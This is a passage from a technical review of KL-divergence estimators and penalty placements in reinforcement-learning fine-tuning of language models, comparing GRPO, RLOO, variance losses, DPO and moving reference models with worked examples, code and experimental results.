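The simplest remedy is to use k2 for the loss and k1 for the measurement. The corrected k3 from *EMA Policy Gradient* works for both. So does K4, a simpler expression from the same paper, which holds k1 fixed and multiplies it by the same ratio, π(y)/sg[π(y)].

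### When k3 misses the tail

k3 is unbiased, but it can still give poor readings from a realistic number of samples. On any batch, the k3 reading minus the k1 reading equals the average of δ minus 1, where δ = π_ref/π. The true average of δ is 1, but much of it may come from responses that the policy almost never gives. A batch that misses them reads low, by up to 1 nat relative to k1. A batch that catches one can read high by any amount.

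Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with a narrow normal distribution as the policy and a wide one as the reference, for which k3 has infinite variance. The true divergence is 1.134. In four trials of 10,000 samples each, k1 gave between 1.126 and 1.135, while k3 gave 0.81, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.98. The trial with the lowest k3 estimate had by far the smallest sample standard deviation, 1.5 compared with 26.7 in the trial with the highest estimate. So a small sample standard deviation for k3 can be a sign that the samples missed the tail.

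Amini and colleagues found the same problem in a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive film reviews. The drift was 6.76 nats, but the k3 estimates averaged 6.28. They attribute the gap to numerical instability in computing δ, though missing rare responses could also lower the average. Responses with extreme ratios were often negative reviews, which the original model wrote readily but the tuned model almost never produced.

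Such skewed noise biases β when the controller caps its error, as Ziegler's does. The controller counts any reading more than 20% above target as 20% above, so the rare high readings can't offset the many low ones. β therefore settles too low, even though k3 is unbiased.

### Per-token averages and old samples

Training code often reports drift per token, but a fixed per-token target lets total drift grow with response length. At 0.15 nats per token, a 24-token response has a total drift of 3.6 nats and a 1,000-token response has 150. Padding a response with tokens on which the two models agree also lowers the average. If a 100-token response has a drift of 15 nats, adding 100 such tokens halves the per-token figure, and a controller would lower β even though total drift is unchanged.

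Samples from an older policy cause a different error. Without importance weights, the average of k1 over old samples is

E_{y∼π_old}[log π(y)/π_ref(y)] = KL(π_old‖π_ref) − KL(π_old‖π)

The second term grows as the current policy moves away from the one that generated the batch, so the reading falls even if the true drift is rising. In the two-response example, suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.5, the old policy 0.7 and the current policy 0.8. The reading is then 0.054 nats, while the true drift is 0.193 nats. A controller would respond to the low reading by lowering β, which allows more drift.

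Importance weights would correct the average, but measuring drift before the first update on each batch is simpler. At that point, the policy being trained is the same as the one that generated the samples, apart from any numerical mismatch between sampler and trainer.

### Using the whole next-token distribution

k1, k2 and k3 use only the probability of the token that the model sampled, although the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Amini and colleagues use all of them. At each position they replace the sampled log-ratio with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, and then add up the positions. The prefixes still come from sampled responses, so this is an estimate, but it is unbiased and never negative. In the film-review test, with one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.11 nats, compared with 0.16 for k1 and 2.54 for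 k3. Tuning k3's control variate to its best coefficient only brought it back to 0.16.

The new estimator can have higher variance than k1, although Amini and colleagues state a theorem that it never does. In the earlier two-token example, at the exponential tilt, its standard deviation is 0.57 nats and k1's is 0.41. The opening X has a negative log-ratio and the token after it usually has a large positive one, so the two partly cancel in k1. The new estimator averages out the first token's log-ratio but keeps the variation in the second position's drift, so this cancellation is lost. The published proof gives each position its own copy of the text and later treats the copies as a single text, which ignores this dependence between positions. Lower variance is therefore an empirical finding for models like the one they tested.

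Applying the same idea to the KL gradient made reward and drift vary much less across five RLHF runs than they did across five runs with the ordinary sampled gradient. In a second comparison, with 18 models trained per method at various values of β, the new method produced 76% of the models on the combined reward-KL frontier and 95% of the frontier models with a drift below 5 nats.

The obstacle is memory, because the trainer needs full distributions from both models at every position, and current vocabularies typically have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. *EMA Policy Gradient* reduces memory use with a top-k estimator. It computes the KL sum exactly for the k most likely tokens, draws one token from the rest, and multiplies that token's log-ratio by the total probability of the rest.

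In the three-answer example at β = 0.2, with each answer treated as one token and k = 1, the most likely answer, B, contributes exactly 0.490 nats. The other two have a total probability of 0.497. If the extra draw is A, the estimate is 0.490 + 0.497 × 3.474 = 2.216; if it is C, the estimate is −0.268. The average is the true drift, 1.346, and the standard deviation is 1.18, compared with 1.72 for k1.

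Differentiating π log(π/π_ref) produces an extra ∇π for each token. These extra terms sum to zero over the whole vocabulary but not over the top k, so an uncorrected loss also pushes probability out of the top k. The top-k estimator corrects this by subtracting a term whose value is zero and whose gradient equals the sum of the extra terms over the top k.

With k = 32, dropping the extra token hardly changed the results. A 3-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions with a search engine averaged 42.2% without it and 42.3% with it. That comparison used the forward KL and measured task accuracy, so we can't use it to estimate the error in drift measured with a truncated sum.

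### When the reference model moves

A KL budget limits how far the policy can move from a reference model. Some methods replace the reference during training because a fixed one can hold back progress. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that a fixed reference restricts the direction of updates, while removing the KL term often leads to incoherent text. *DARA* (2026), which trains models to allocate advertising budgets, found that numerical precision deteriorated under a fixed reference, so it periodically resets the reference to a recent policy.

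Each reset starts a new budget, and the policy's total distance from the original model can exceed the sum of the budgets. In the three-answer example, a first stage with 1 nat takes the policy to β = 0.228. If that policy becomes the reference and the second stage also has 1 nat, the policy ends 3.96 nats from the original model and answers A 90% of the time. The unconstrained optimum, always answering A, is only 0.11 nats from this new policy. In a third stage the budget therefore no longer binds, and the policy reaches the optimum, 4.605 nats from the original model.

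*EMA Policy Gradient* moves the reference continuously. Its reference weights are an exponential moving average of the policy's weights:

θ_ref ← 0.99 θ_ref + 0.01 θ

The best setting in its search experiments applied this update every ten training steps, so the reference reflects roughly the last thousand steps. If the policy stops changing, the reference converges to it and the KL gradient vanishes. The stationarity condition is then ∇E[r] = 0 for any β.

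With a moving-average reference, β controls how fast the policy moves instead of where it stops. In the paper's linear approximation, the reward gradient is constant and the KL penalty pulls the policy back in proportion to its gap from the reference. If the averaging update runs at every step and the penalty closes 1% of the gap per step, the policy moves steadily at half its unpenalised speed, whereas with a fixed reference the same penalty would stop it.

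Moving the reference can still improve results. On the search tasks, average accuracy rose from 31.2% with a fixed reference to 34.8% with the moving average. The method needs no extra memory because the average replaces the original reference model. But a developer who wants to limit drift from the original model must keep a copy of it and measure against that copy.

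## Which training methods have the constrained optimum as their solution?

Several training methods have the exponential tilt as their solution. Policy-gradient methods reach it using samples from the current policy. Other methods fit the equal-value condition directly or fit a preference model derived from it, and these can learn from older data.

### Policy gradients with a correct KL term

The corrected policy gradients differ from a GRPO-style update in a few lines of code. In the code below, one prompt has G responses, `r` holds their rewards, and `logp` and `ref` hold the log-probabilities of whole responses under the policy and the reference model.

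```
ratio = logp - ref

# GRPO-style: biased
adv   = (r - r.mean()) / r.std()
k3    = exp(-ratio) - 1 + ratio
loss  = (-adv * logp + beta * k3).mean()

# k1 in reward, leave-one-out baseline: unbiased
value = r - beta * stop_gradient(ratio)
adv   = (value - value.mean()) * G / (G - 1)
loss  = (-adv * logp).mean()

# k2 in loss: unbiased
adv   = (r - r.mean()) * G / (G - 1)
loss  = (-adv * logp + beta * ratio**2 / 2).mean()
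```

The factor G/(G − 1) turns the group mean into the mean of the other responses. Leaving it out is harmless when k1 is in the reward, but raises the effective multiplier when k2 is in the loss.

The two corrected versions have the same average update but different noise. The k1 version's noise vanishes at the tilt. The k2 version centres the rewards but not the log-ratios. In the three-answer example at β = 0.2, the coefficient on each response therefore averages −0.27 at the tilt, and the resulting updates cancel only over many samples. Centring the log-ratios as well removes this noise.

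Putting the penalty in the reward is the older practice, which Shah and colleagues trace to stochastic optimal control. Liu and colleagues point out that it also has a practical benefit in PPO-style code, because a penalty merged into the reward automatically gets the importance weight and clipping that PPO applies to the advantage. They note that ProRL, a method for long training runs, already uses k2 in the loss.

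Both versions assume that the samples come from the current policy and that the log-ratio covers the whole response. Samples from an older policy need the importance weights described earlier.

### Penalising unequal values

At the tilt, the value v(y) = r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is the same for every response. We can therefore train the policy by penalising differences in value:

L = ½ Var_{y∼q}[v(y)]

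Here q is whatever policy supplied the responses, and the gradient treats it as fixed. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if v is constant over the responses that q can produce. If q can produce every response that the reference model can, a constant v means that π is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). Since probabilities sum to one, π must be the tilt. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give this proof in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* and call the condition that v is constant "generation consistency".

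The loss never needs the normalising constant Z. Writing the reward in terms of the tilt gives

v(y) = β log[π*(y)/π(y)] + β log Z

and subtracting the average value removes β log Z, because it is the same for every response.

Dropping the constant without subtracting the average changes the solution. Minimising the average of v(y)² over samples from the reference model pushes every v(y) towards zero, but they can't all be zero unless Z is 1. In the three-answer example, Z is 4.6, and minimising this loss gives a policy with probabilities of about 0.05 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.51 for C. Its expected reward is 0.27, less than half of the tilt's 0.574.

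*GVPO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) derives the variance loss from the gradient. Most training methods multiply each response's score function by a weight, and *GVPO* observes that Z cancels whenever the weights within a group sum to zero. Its method, Group Variance Policy Optimization, sets each response's weight to its centred reward minus β times its centred log-ratio.

Trajectory balance comes from work on generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a given score. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, use the tilt's unnormalised probability, π_ref exp(r/β), as that score. The loss for one response is

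(log Z + log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β)²

Z can be a learned function of the prompt, but Bartoldson and colleagues replace log Z with the group's average of log π_ref − log π + r/β. The bracket then becomes the group's average value minus the response's value, all divided by β, so the loss equals the variance loss up to a constant factor. The group average is not a good estimate of log Z until training is nearly finished. In the three-answer example, it starts at 0.525 on average, while log Z is 1.526. This error does no harm because the loss only requires subtracting the average.

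In code the variance loss takes two lines:

```
value = r - beta * ratio
loss  = value.var() / 2
```

If `var` divides by G − 1, the gradient of this loss for each response is exactly β times that of the leave-one-out version above. So on fresh samples, all three variance methods perform the RLOO update with a different step size, as Tang and colleagues note for their method. *GVPO++* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) lists eight competing methods as lacking a guarantee of the optimal solution, but RLOO is not among them.

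### Learning from other policies' samples

The variance loss is particularly simple when each response has its own softmax logit. The softmax subtracts the same number from every logit to get the log-probabilities, and centring removes that number along with log Z. The loss is then a quadratic function of the logits, with no local minima apart from the global one. Up to the factor β, a descent step changes the logit of response a in proportion to

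q(a) [v(a) − v̄], where v̄ is the average value under q

The policy gradient has π(a) in place of q(a), so it starts at only about 0.0001 on the earlier problem that the reference model solves once in 10,000 attempts. If half of each group is correct solutions from another source, the corresponding term in the variance update is 0.25. The group still needs some wrong answers, because a group with equal rewards gives no update at the start of training.

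Tang and colleagues tested this on a small tabular problem, drawing all samples from the reference model. The variance loss converged to the constrained optimum. A policy gradient with a separate, exact KL gradient did not, because the reward part of its update was averaged over the reference model instead of the current policy.

Although the loss has the right minimum, a large network is not guaranteed to reach it from arbitrary data, and recent samples still help in practice. Bartoldson and colleagues keep generated responses in a buffer and draw some from the newest batch and others by reward. When they lowered the newest batch's share from 50% to 40% on a summarisation task, the win rate fell from 0.82 to 0.67. Tang and colleagues warn that learning can become unstable when the samples are very old.

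### Which reference model GVPO uses

GVPO's guarantee applies to its loss for a fixed reference model, but the published algorithm replaces the reference with the latest policy at every step. *GVPO++* proves that if every step reaches its own optimum, n steps solve the original problem with a multiplier of β/n, as we found earlier for periodic replacement.

The main run in *GVPO* used β = 0.1 and took about 12 hours at 6 to 8 minutes per step, or roughly 100 steps. Under the theorem's assumption, the effective KL coefficient relative to the starting model would have been about 0.001, and a longer run would lower it further. A developer who wants the constrained optimum for a stated β therefore has to pass the loss the log-probabilities of the frozen reference model instead of those of the previous policy.

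An experiment in the same paper shows that both parts of the KL term are necessary. Expanding the square gives a reward term and two terms from the KL penalty, the variance of log π and its covariance with log π_ref. When Zhang and colleagues removed either of these two terms, the model produced incoherent text and scored zero on all five mathematics benchmarks.

The quadratic form explains both failures. Without the variance term, the loss is linear in the logits and has no minimum. Without the covariance term, it has a minimum at π ∝ exp(r/β), which ignores the reference model. Strings with the same reward are then equally likely, and nearly all possible strings are gibberish.

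### A variance loss that can collapse

The gradient must hold the sampling policy fixed. Tang and colleagues also tried a version that samples from the current policy and differentiates through the sampling. This adds a term that lowers the probability of responses whose value is far above or below the average. The second version does not generally lead to the optimal policy, although they write that both do.

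The tilt is the only policy with full support where the variance is zero. But the variance also approaches zero as the policy concentrates on a single response, even a bad one. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer 10% of the time, rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.2. The tilt gives the correct answer 94.3% of the time. With the differentiated sampler, a policy that starts out correct less than about 25% of the time moves towards never giving the correct answer, so a run that starts at the reference model's 10% fails.

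In Tang and colleagues' own experiment, this version raised test accuracy by 7 points, compared with 4 for the ordinary update. They had first fine-tuned the model on the training problems, so it may already have solved many of them. In that case, lowering the probability of outliers would mostly have removed wrong answers.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from human choices between pairs of responses. It needs neither a reward model nor new samples. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which people prefer response a to response b with probability

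P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

At the tilt, the reward difference equals the difference between the two charges, β log(π*/π_ref), and Z cancels once more. DPO substitutes the policy being trained for π* and maximises the likelihood of the observed choices. If people chose w over l, the loss is

−log σ(m), with m = β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)]

Suppose people prefer a to b with probability p, and let m be the margin of a over b. The expected loss is lowest when σ(m) = p. If the Bradley-Terry model holds for r, then m = r(a) − r(b) at this minimum, so the ratio of the two responses' probabilities is the same as under the tilt. If chains of compared pairs connect all the responses, these ratios determine the whole policy.

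Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under the further condition that the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response the higher probability in every pair. Otherwise, according to their theorem, the two methods optimise different objectives.

The three-answer example fails their condition. The Bradley-Terry model implies that people prefer A to B 62% of the time, but at β = 0.2 the tilt makes A only 0.64 times as likely as B. DPO's average loss still reaches its minimum at this ratio, where the margin equals the reward difference of 0.5. The derivation doesn't require the condition because it uses the reward difference, which is positive whichever response the policy favours.

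When the choice probabilities are accurate, the "only if" part of the theorem is therefore wrong. The condition determines whether the solution that DPO and RLHF share ranks the preferred response first. This is still useful, because DPO's loss can fall steadily while the policy continues to favour the less preferred response. Yang and colleagues propose constraints that rule this out, but where those constraints bind, the solution is no longer the tilt.

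They also warn that DPO's gradient weakens before it has corrected the policy's ranking. The factor σ(−m), which multiplies the gradient for a chosen response, starts at 0.5. For A against B, it falls only to 0.36 by the time the two are equally likely. Long responses can differ far more in reference probability. If the chosen response starts e²⁰ times less likely than the rejected one, the factor falls to 0.018 by that point.

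Limited data breaks the equivalence. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, which makes each preference look certain. If the model can set each response's probability separately, the fitted margin grows without limit for any β. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that found this tendency in DPO.

Repeated labels improve the policy's log-odds slowly, because converting a reward difference to log-odds divides its error by β. After 100 comparisons of A and B, the standard error of the reward difference is about 0.21. At β = 0.2, this becomes 1.03 in log-odds, or a factor of 2.8 in relative probability. A reward model fitted separately to the same labels has the same sampling error, and dividing by β amplifies it equally. But developers can check a separate reward model on held-out comparisons before they train a policy on it.

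### Limited networks and missing responses

When a network can't represent the tilt, these methods no longer all reach the same solution. The earlier one-parameter policy, for example, can raise or lower the probability of A but keeps B and C in their original proportion. The policy gradient settles at a probability of 0.48 for A and an expected reward of 0.53. The variance loss gives the same result if its samples come from the current policy. If the samples are spread equally over A, B and C, the variance loss settles at a probability of 0.30 for A and an expected reward of 0.37.

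The uniform sampler weights B and C equally in the fit, although the policy gives C four times the probability of B. The penalised objective falls from 0.225 to 0.212. So the variance loss can be used with any sampler only if the network is flexible enough.

*GVPO* notes that a policy with a softmax output meets the support condition automatically, because it gives every response a positive probability. But many samplers cut off unlikely tokens, and a buffer of saved responses is finite, so either can break the condition by leaving out some responses. Tang and colleagues avoid the cut-off by sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1.

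Suppose the samples in the three-answer example contain B and C but never A. With separate logits and β = 0.2, training settles at probabilities of 0.011 for A, 0.735 for B and 0.254 for C. The measured loss is exactly zero because B and C have equal values, but the tilt gives A a probability of 0.323. DPO has the same weakness if nobody compared A with another answer. Fresh sampling avoids it in principle, because A eventually comes up, but in practice no run will sample a response with a probability of one in a billion.

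| Method | Data it needs | If the network can't represent the tilt | If a response never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward or k2 in loss | Fresh responses with rewards | Settles where the stated objective is stationary | Only the normalisation changes its probability |
| Variance loss | Responses with rewards, from any policy with full support | Result depends on the sampler | The loss can be zero at the wrong policy |
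| DPO | Linked pairs with reliable choice frequencies | Result depends on the pairs | The loss doesn't determine its probability |

Finite groups do not by themselves bias the variance loss: if the samples come from a fixed policy and the loss divides by G − 1, where G is the group size, its average over groups is correct even for groups of two. The updates are noisy, however, because each depends on the log-ratio of an entire response. Bartoldson and colleagues used 20 responses per prompt, where comparable methods use about 4, and reduced the number of prompts to keep the batch small. Ou and colleagues report a similar problem with group averages in image generation and train a second network to predict the mean instead. That network's errors cancel on average with fresh samples, but with older ones they can shift the solution.

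### Reasons to keep a biased estimator

A biased estimator can be more accurate when samples are scarce. Let its bias be b and its variance per sample s², and let an unbiased estimator have the larger variance S². After n samples, their expected squared errors are b² + s²/n and S²/n, so the biased one is closer to the true gradient as long as

n < (S² − s²)/b²

With S² = 1, s² = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the limit is 320 samples. The biased estimator is therefore better for a single update with a batch of 64 responses, but the unbiased one is better over ten updates at nearly the same policy, which together use 640 samples. This is why bias matters more near the end of a long run than at the start.

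This argument supports token-level importance weights, which avoid the very high variance of whole-response weights. It is a weaker defence of using k3 in the loss, because k3's low variance as an estimate of drift does not carry over to its gradient. In the two-response example, when the policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the standard deviation of the sampled KL gradient is 0.45 for k3 and 0.26 for k2.

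Stability and simplicity are better reasons. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the reward update about the same size when the reward's units change. Per-token losses also fit existing trainers, whose other settings developers have already tuned. If the policy stays close to the reference model, or β is tiny, correcting the KL gradient changes little. A developer may also want the forward-KL penalty that k3 applies.

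Anyone who trains with a biased update can still check how far the policy is from the tilt. When the policy is near the tilt, Var[v]/(2β), computed from fresh responses to the same prompt, approximates the loss in the penalised objective. At the k3 resting policy in the three-answer example, this estimate is 0.059, which is clearly above zero even though the average k3 update is zero. The true loss is 0.100, and the estimate is too low because the policy is well away from the tilt.

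## Do the biases matter in trained language models?

In small examples, we can calculate how much a biased KL gradient changes the policy that training converges to. A language model shares its parameters across all prompts, and most runs stop before they converge, so only experiments can show how much the bias matters in language models. Four papers directly compare KL estimators or placements of the KL term. The table lists what each paper held fixed, because two estimators with the same β can allow different amounts of drift from the reference policy.

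| Paper | Models and task | What it compares | Held fixed | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mathematics | k1 and k3, each in reward and in loss | β | 3, for final scores |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B, mathematics | k1, k2 and k3 in loss, and no penalty | β | Not stated |
| Tang and Munos | Llama 8B, mathematics | k1 and k3 in loss, and the correct gradient | Neither; they plot reward against drift | Not stated |
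| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Importance-weighted KL terms, GRPO and DAPO | Neither | None given with the scores |

In all four studies, the reward comes from a program that checks the answer. None of them tests classic RLHF, where the KL constraint also protects against errors in a learned reward model.

### Four placements on mathematics problems

Shah and colleagues trained on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition questions. They used RLOO with five responses per problem, at most 1,024 tokens per response, and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, so that normalisation can't affect the comparison.

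With k3 in the reward, accuracy collapsed completely or partly at every β. This fits the derivation, in which putting k3 in the reward corresponds to an objective with no maximum.

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1. A figure caption lists the Qwen run at β = 0.1 as unstable, but the text lists it as stable. The stable Qwen runs performed much like training without a penalty, as expected if the penalty's average gradient is zero.

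The instability probably comes from the noise that k1 adds. Differentiating k1 as a loss changes each response's coefficient from its advantage A to A − β, which is equivalent to raising the baseline by β. Liu and colleagues call this the inverse of the usual variance reduction. Suppose correct responses have an advantage of 0.5 and incorrect ones −0.5. At β = 1 the coefficients become −0.5 and −1.5, so the update pushes down every response in the batch, including the correct ones. The extra push averages to zero over infinitely many samples, but in a finite batch it moves probability towards responses that are not in the batch.

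k3 in the loss and k1 in the reward both trained stably, and both did better with a lower β. After 250 steps, k1 in the reward was ahead on every test. Two of the tests were mathematics sets, MATH500 and MATH², and three were college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement over k3 in the loss was 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on science. If k3 scored 40% on a test, a relative improvement of 19% would be 7.6 percentage points.

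Llama showed the opposite pattern, with relative gains of 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on science. So the experiments support an advantage for k1 in the reward, but not the more specific idea that a correct gradient mainly helps a model generalise beyond its training domain. The final scores average 32 responses per question across three seeds. The paper mentions seeds only for these evaluations and doesn't report training each configuration three times.

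An appendix experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the gradient. Using the same estimate in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient, so k3 in both should behave like k1 in the reward. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1. The three unbiased configurations (k1 in the reward, k1 in both and k3 in both) all beat k3 in the loss. k1 in the reward was best on mathematics, and k3 in both was best on science. k3 in both and k3 in the loss use the same estimator, so the difference between them must come from the part of the gradient that the loss alone omits. But restoring that part changes the strength of the penalty as well as its direction.

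They also tracked two quantities during training, on MATH problems and on biology questions. KL(π_ref‖π) stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as expected from k3's gradient. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, stayed lower with k1 in the reward. They conclude that neither measurement explains the difference in scores.

The first result seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that KL(π_ref‖π) predicts forgetting. On that basis, k3 should have preserved more of the model's other abilities, yet it scored lower on science. However, the science scores may not measure forgetting alone, because practice at mathematical reasoning can also improve them.

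### What an equal β leaves open

k1 in the reward might do better because it uses drift more efficiently, or because it restrains the policy less at the same β. The single-draw formulas make the second explanation plausible. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 30% of the time and the reward is 1 or 0. The table gives the success rate at which each method would settle.

| β | Correct KL gradient | k3 in loss |
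|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 93.2% |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 81.1% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 54.8% |

At the three lower values of β, k3 restrains the policy more on a problem of this difficulty. A developer using k3 could recover some of the lost accuracy by lowering β, without correcting the gradient. This is only a possible explanation, because the calculation ignores the token-by-token form of the loss and a run of 250 steps may stop well before it converges. Testing it would require the scores together with KL(π‖π_ref), but the paper reports KL(π_ref‖π).

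### k2 against k3

Liu and colleagues compared the k2 loss, whose gradient is correct on fresh samples, with the k3 loss. They trained with GRPO on 7,300 mathematics prompts, using 32 prompts and eight responses per prompt at each step. They set β to 0.5 for every penalty, more than 12 times the default of 0.04 that Vojnovic and Yun mention for TRL. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests and on three general reasoning tests.

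| KL term | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| None | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

k2 kept the policy closer to the reference model than k3 did, and its rewards varied less. Its scores were slightly lower in all four columns. With β fixed, we can't tell whether k3 found a better policy or simply moved further along the same trade-off.

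The gaps between k2 and k3 are also small. On MATH-500, which has 500 questions, k2 scored 64.2% and k3 scored 65.4%. If the model answers each question once, each score has a standard error of about 2.1 points, not counting differences between training runs. Small evaluations can mislead. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a ranking based on 36 samples changed order when the evaluation grew to 500.

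The difference between training with either penalty and training without one is much larger than this noise. For the 7B model, training without a KL term gained 22 points on mathematics, while training with k3 at β = 0.5 gained 12. The strength of the penalty therefore mattered far more here than the choice between k2 and k3.

k1 in the loss behaved almost exactly like no penalty on the smaller model. On the 7B model, the policy suddenly moved further from the reference model late in training, while its accuracy stayed about the same. Liu and colleagues attribute the jump to k1's added noise. Their runs were less dramatic than those of Shah and colleagues, but both sets of results agree that k1 in the loss provides no useful restraint.

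### Small and large amounts of drift

Tang and Munos plotted training reward against drift to avoid the problem of comparing methods at equal β. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with four samples per gradient estimate. With k1 in the loss, the model drifted furthest for a given reward, whatever the value of β. The correct per-sample gradient and k3 in the loss gave similar curves, including in a direct comparison at β = 0.001.

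They suggest that the policies had not moved far enough for the direction of the divergence to matter. Splitting the loss into tokens also makes k3 more accurate. If a 1,000-token response has a total log-ratio of −20, spread evenly, each token has a log-ratio of −0.02. The correct coefficient for that token's own drift is −0.02, and k3 gives −0.0202. k3 is therefore accurate for typical tokens even when the whole response has a large log-ratio, but it can be very inaccurate for the few tokens whose probabilities have changed a lot.

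The same calculation for whole responses would give k3 a coefficient of about −485 million, where the correct one is −20. The choice of estimator therefore matters more for methods that work with whole sequences. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. It compares the KL estimates and gradient norms of k1, k2 and k3 during training, and calls the choice critical for stable sequence-level optimisation.

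Per-token k3 made little progress in the distillation experiment described earlier. The KL term was the entire objective there, so no reward gradient could compensate for the estimator's errors. Tang and Munos expect larger differences in long reinforcement-learning runs than in their own short ones, but leave testing this to future experiments.

### Correcting the importance weight

Zhang and colleagues restored the importance weight that GRPO leaves out of its KL term. Their method, RPG, has a differentiable version and a REINFORCE-style version that holds the weights fixed. They trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps on 13,900 mathematics problems, with an 8K-token context, and tested it on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The table shows each run's best score.

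| Method | KL penalty | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | k3 in loss, unweighted | 44.0% | 40.6% |
| DAPO | None | 57.4% | 47.4% |
| RPG | KL(π_old‖π) | 61.8% | 48.7% |
| RPG | KL(π‖π_old) | 52.6% | 49.4% |
| RPG-REINFORCE | KL(π_old‖π) | 59.6% | 50.3% |
| RPG-REINFORCE | KL(π‖π_old) | 57.8% | 52.1% |

Every version of RPG beat GRPO by a wide margin, but the KL correction was only one of several differences. RPG also used a wider clipping range and DAPO's prompt filtering. Its KL term penalises divergence from π_old, a recent policy that the trainer replaces periodically, whereas GRPO's penalises divergence from a reference model.

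DAPO is a fairer comparison because it uses the same clipping range and filtering as RPG. The RPG versions scored between 4.8 points below and 4.4 points above DAPO on AIME 2024, and between 1.3 and 4.7 points above it on AIME 2025. Each AIME set has 30 problems and the scores average 32 answers to each problem, so sampling alone gives a standard error of up to 1.6 points. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score also biases every row upward somewhat.

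Neither direction of the divergence was consistently better. In both versions of RPG, KL(π_old‖π) did better on AIME 2024 and KL(π‖π_old) did better on AIME 2025. If the direction of the penalty had a large effect on accuracy, we would expect to see it here, because the paper derives the correct gradient for each direction.

### Whether to charge tokens for later drift

Moving k1 from the loss to the reward penalises each token for the drift from the reference policy that follows it. That is correct for the stated objective, but *EMA Policy Gradient* advises against it for reasoning models and agents. It argues that when responses are long and rewards are reliable, penalising a token for all later drift doesn't help, and that developers should put a token-level KL term in the loss instead.

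Noise from the later log-ratios is one possible reason for the disagreement with Shah and colleagues. Responses in their main experiments had at most 1,024 tokens, while reasoning traces can be many times longer.

The main results in *EMA Policy Gradient* don't establish whether the biases matter, because they combine the moving-average reference model with the top-k KL estimate. Compared with GRPO, the method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's score from 50.8% to 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, and a 3-billion-parameter search agent's score from 29.7% to 45.8% on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* tested the later-drift term more directly and, as reported earlier, found that it helped a 30-billion-parameter model and hurt a 4-billion-parameter one.

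### Training on older samples

Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with the sampler lagging 5, 10 or 20 updates behind the trainer. They used Dr. GRPO with β = 0.005 on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, but unstable with the other two placements and with no KL term. The result was the same for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with a lag of 10, and k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss on every evaluation. In another test, k1 in the reward remained stable when the trainer split each batch of 1,024 into four updates.

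All four placements have biased gradients on old samples, so unbiasedness can't explain this ranking. Another explanation is that, as shown earlier, the exponential tilt remains a resting point on old samples if the code subtracts the k1 penalty before it centres the rewards, but this doesn't hold for k3 in the loss.

Methods other than the penalty can also stabilise this kind of training. According to Shah and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues found that regularly resetting the reference policy can close the performance gap between runs with and without a KL term.

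### Training without a KL term

The strongest argument that these biases matter little is that many developers have removed the KL term, which contains them. DAPO and several of the recent recipes mentioned earlier drop it. This lets the policy move further from the reference model and saves the memory that model would occupy.

In the controlled experiments, accuracy on checkable tasks was higher without a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues found that runs without a penalty were far more accurate than runs with k2 or k3. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs, using 15,000 generated problems and β = 0.1. Training without a penalty did best there, while k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward tended to reduce accuracy.

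A very small β has nearly the same effect as no penalty. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time and β is 0.001. The exponentially tilted policy would solve it practically every time, and training with k3 in the loss would settle at a 99.9% success rate. Correcting the gradient can raise the final success rate by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

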